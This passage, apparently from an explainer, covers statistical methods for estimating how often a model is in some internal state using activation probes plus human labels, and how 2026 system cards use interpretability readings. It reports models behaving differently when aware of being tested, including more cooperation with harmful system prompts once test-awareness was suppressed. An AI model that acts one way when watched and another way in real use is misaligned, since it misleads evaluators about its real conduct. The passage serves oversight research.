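Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled responses in the state according to the humans, and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of the same responses that the probe flags. The weight $\lambda$ no longer has anything to do with cost. Setting it to 0 uses only the labels, setting it to 1 gives the plain method, and $\lambda^*$ gives the smallest variance. The results for the two probes are:

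| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 9.0% | 1.43 |
| Better probe, plain method | 8.0% | 1.25 |
| Better probe, tuned | 8.4% | 1.03 |
| Worse probe, plain method | 8.0% | 1.75 |
| Worse probe, tuned | 8.7% | 1.32 |

After tuning, even the worse probe helps a little, and the better one improves precision as much as about 375 extra labels would. With enough labelled data, the tuned method is never less precise than the labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that it can do worse when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. For a state that occurs in 9% of responses, 15 labels would include only one or two positive cases, so an evaluator would need many more.

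The simple correction described earlier, which uses the probe's catch rate and false positive rate, is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With the better probe it gives 7.8%, but if the evaluator estimates both rates from the same 400 labels, the standard error is about 1.5 points, slightly larger than without the probe. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

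The labelled responses must be a random sample. If humans label only cases where the probe and judge disagree, the probe's error rate on those cases won't match its error rate on the rest. Any mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the estimate.

The same calculation can measure what a probe adds to a judge. The evaluator first applies the method to the judge's verdicts alone, then to a score that combines the judge and the probe. If the standard error hardly changes, the probe adds little to the estimate, even if its AUROC is high.

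### Activation readings in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic uses activation readings largely to investigate behaviour and to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests, not to replace them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the analysis of model internals under "Reliability of this alignment assessment", separately from the automated behavioural audit.

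In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features contribute to an output), and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). These methods can suggest an explanation that nobody had thought to train a probe for, but their error rates are harder to measure than those of a probe with a threshold.

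Anthropic also suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, to see whether awareness of testing affected its behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, quotes the finding that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, while other tests showed limited effects. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests indicate. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do this in real use too. According to the commentary, the suppression made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so the experiment may have underestimated how much awareness affects behaviour.

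In the behavioural audit reported in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's evaluation awareness to a specific choice or action. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

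This objection is fair because a reader can't tell from the 43% whether the model would have behaved worse, better or about the same without the awareness. The judge's mistakes can also affect the score, since the judge decides whether the readings explain a choice. An experiment like the one on Opus 4.6 would provide more direct evidence, especially if Anthropic could show that the suppression had worked.

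### What outside evaluators would need

An ordinary interface that returns only text lets outside evaluators grade the output but not read the activations. Anthropic ran most of the tests for Mythos 5.1 itself. Its general description of external testing says that outside evaluators may receive versions of the model with or without harmlessness training, but doesn't mention activations. The access they would need depends on what they want to do:

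| Task | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Use an existing check | The check's score for each response |
| Build or refit a probe | Activations at chosen layers and tokens, for the evaluator's own prompts |
| Test whether the model uses the state | The ability to steer the model or remove a direction, and to read the replies |
| Look for drift after an update | The same access to the old and new versions |
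| Measure what the check adds | Both verdicts on each response, and independent labels |

A developer could allow the check without handing over the model's weights by running the evaluators' code on its own computers and returning the results. The evaluators would then have to trust that it had used the right model. Running the transcripts through an open model and reading that model's activations, as in *AgentDecept*, would not replace access to the internals of the developer's model.

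Measuring what the check adds requires only results that a developer already has, not activations, but totals aren't enough. If a system card reports only that a judge flagged 5% of transcripts and a probe flagged 7%, the probe could have flagged every transcript that the judge did, or none of them.
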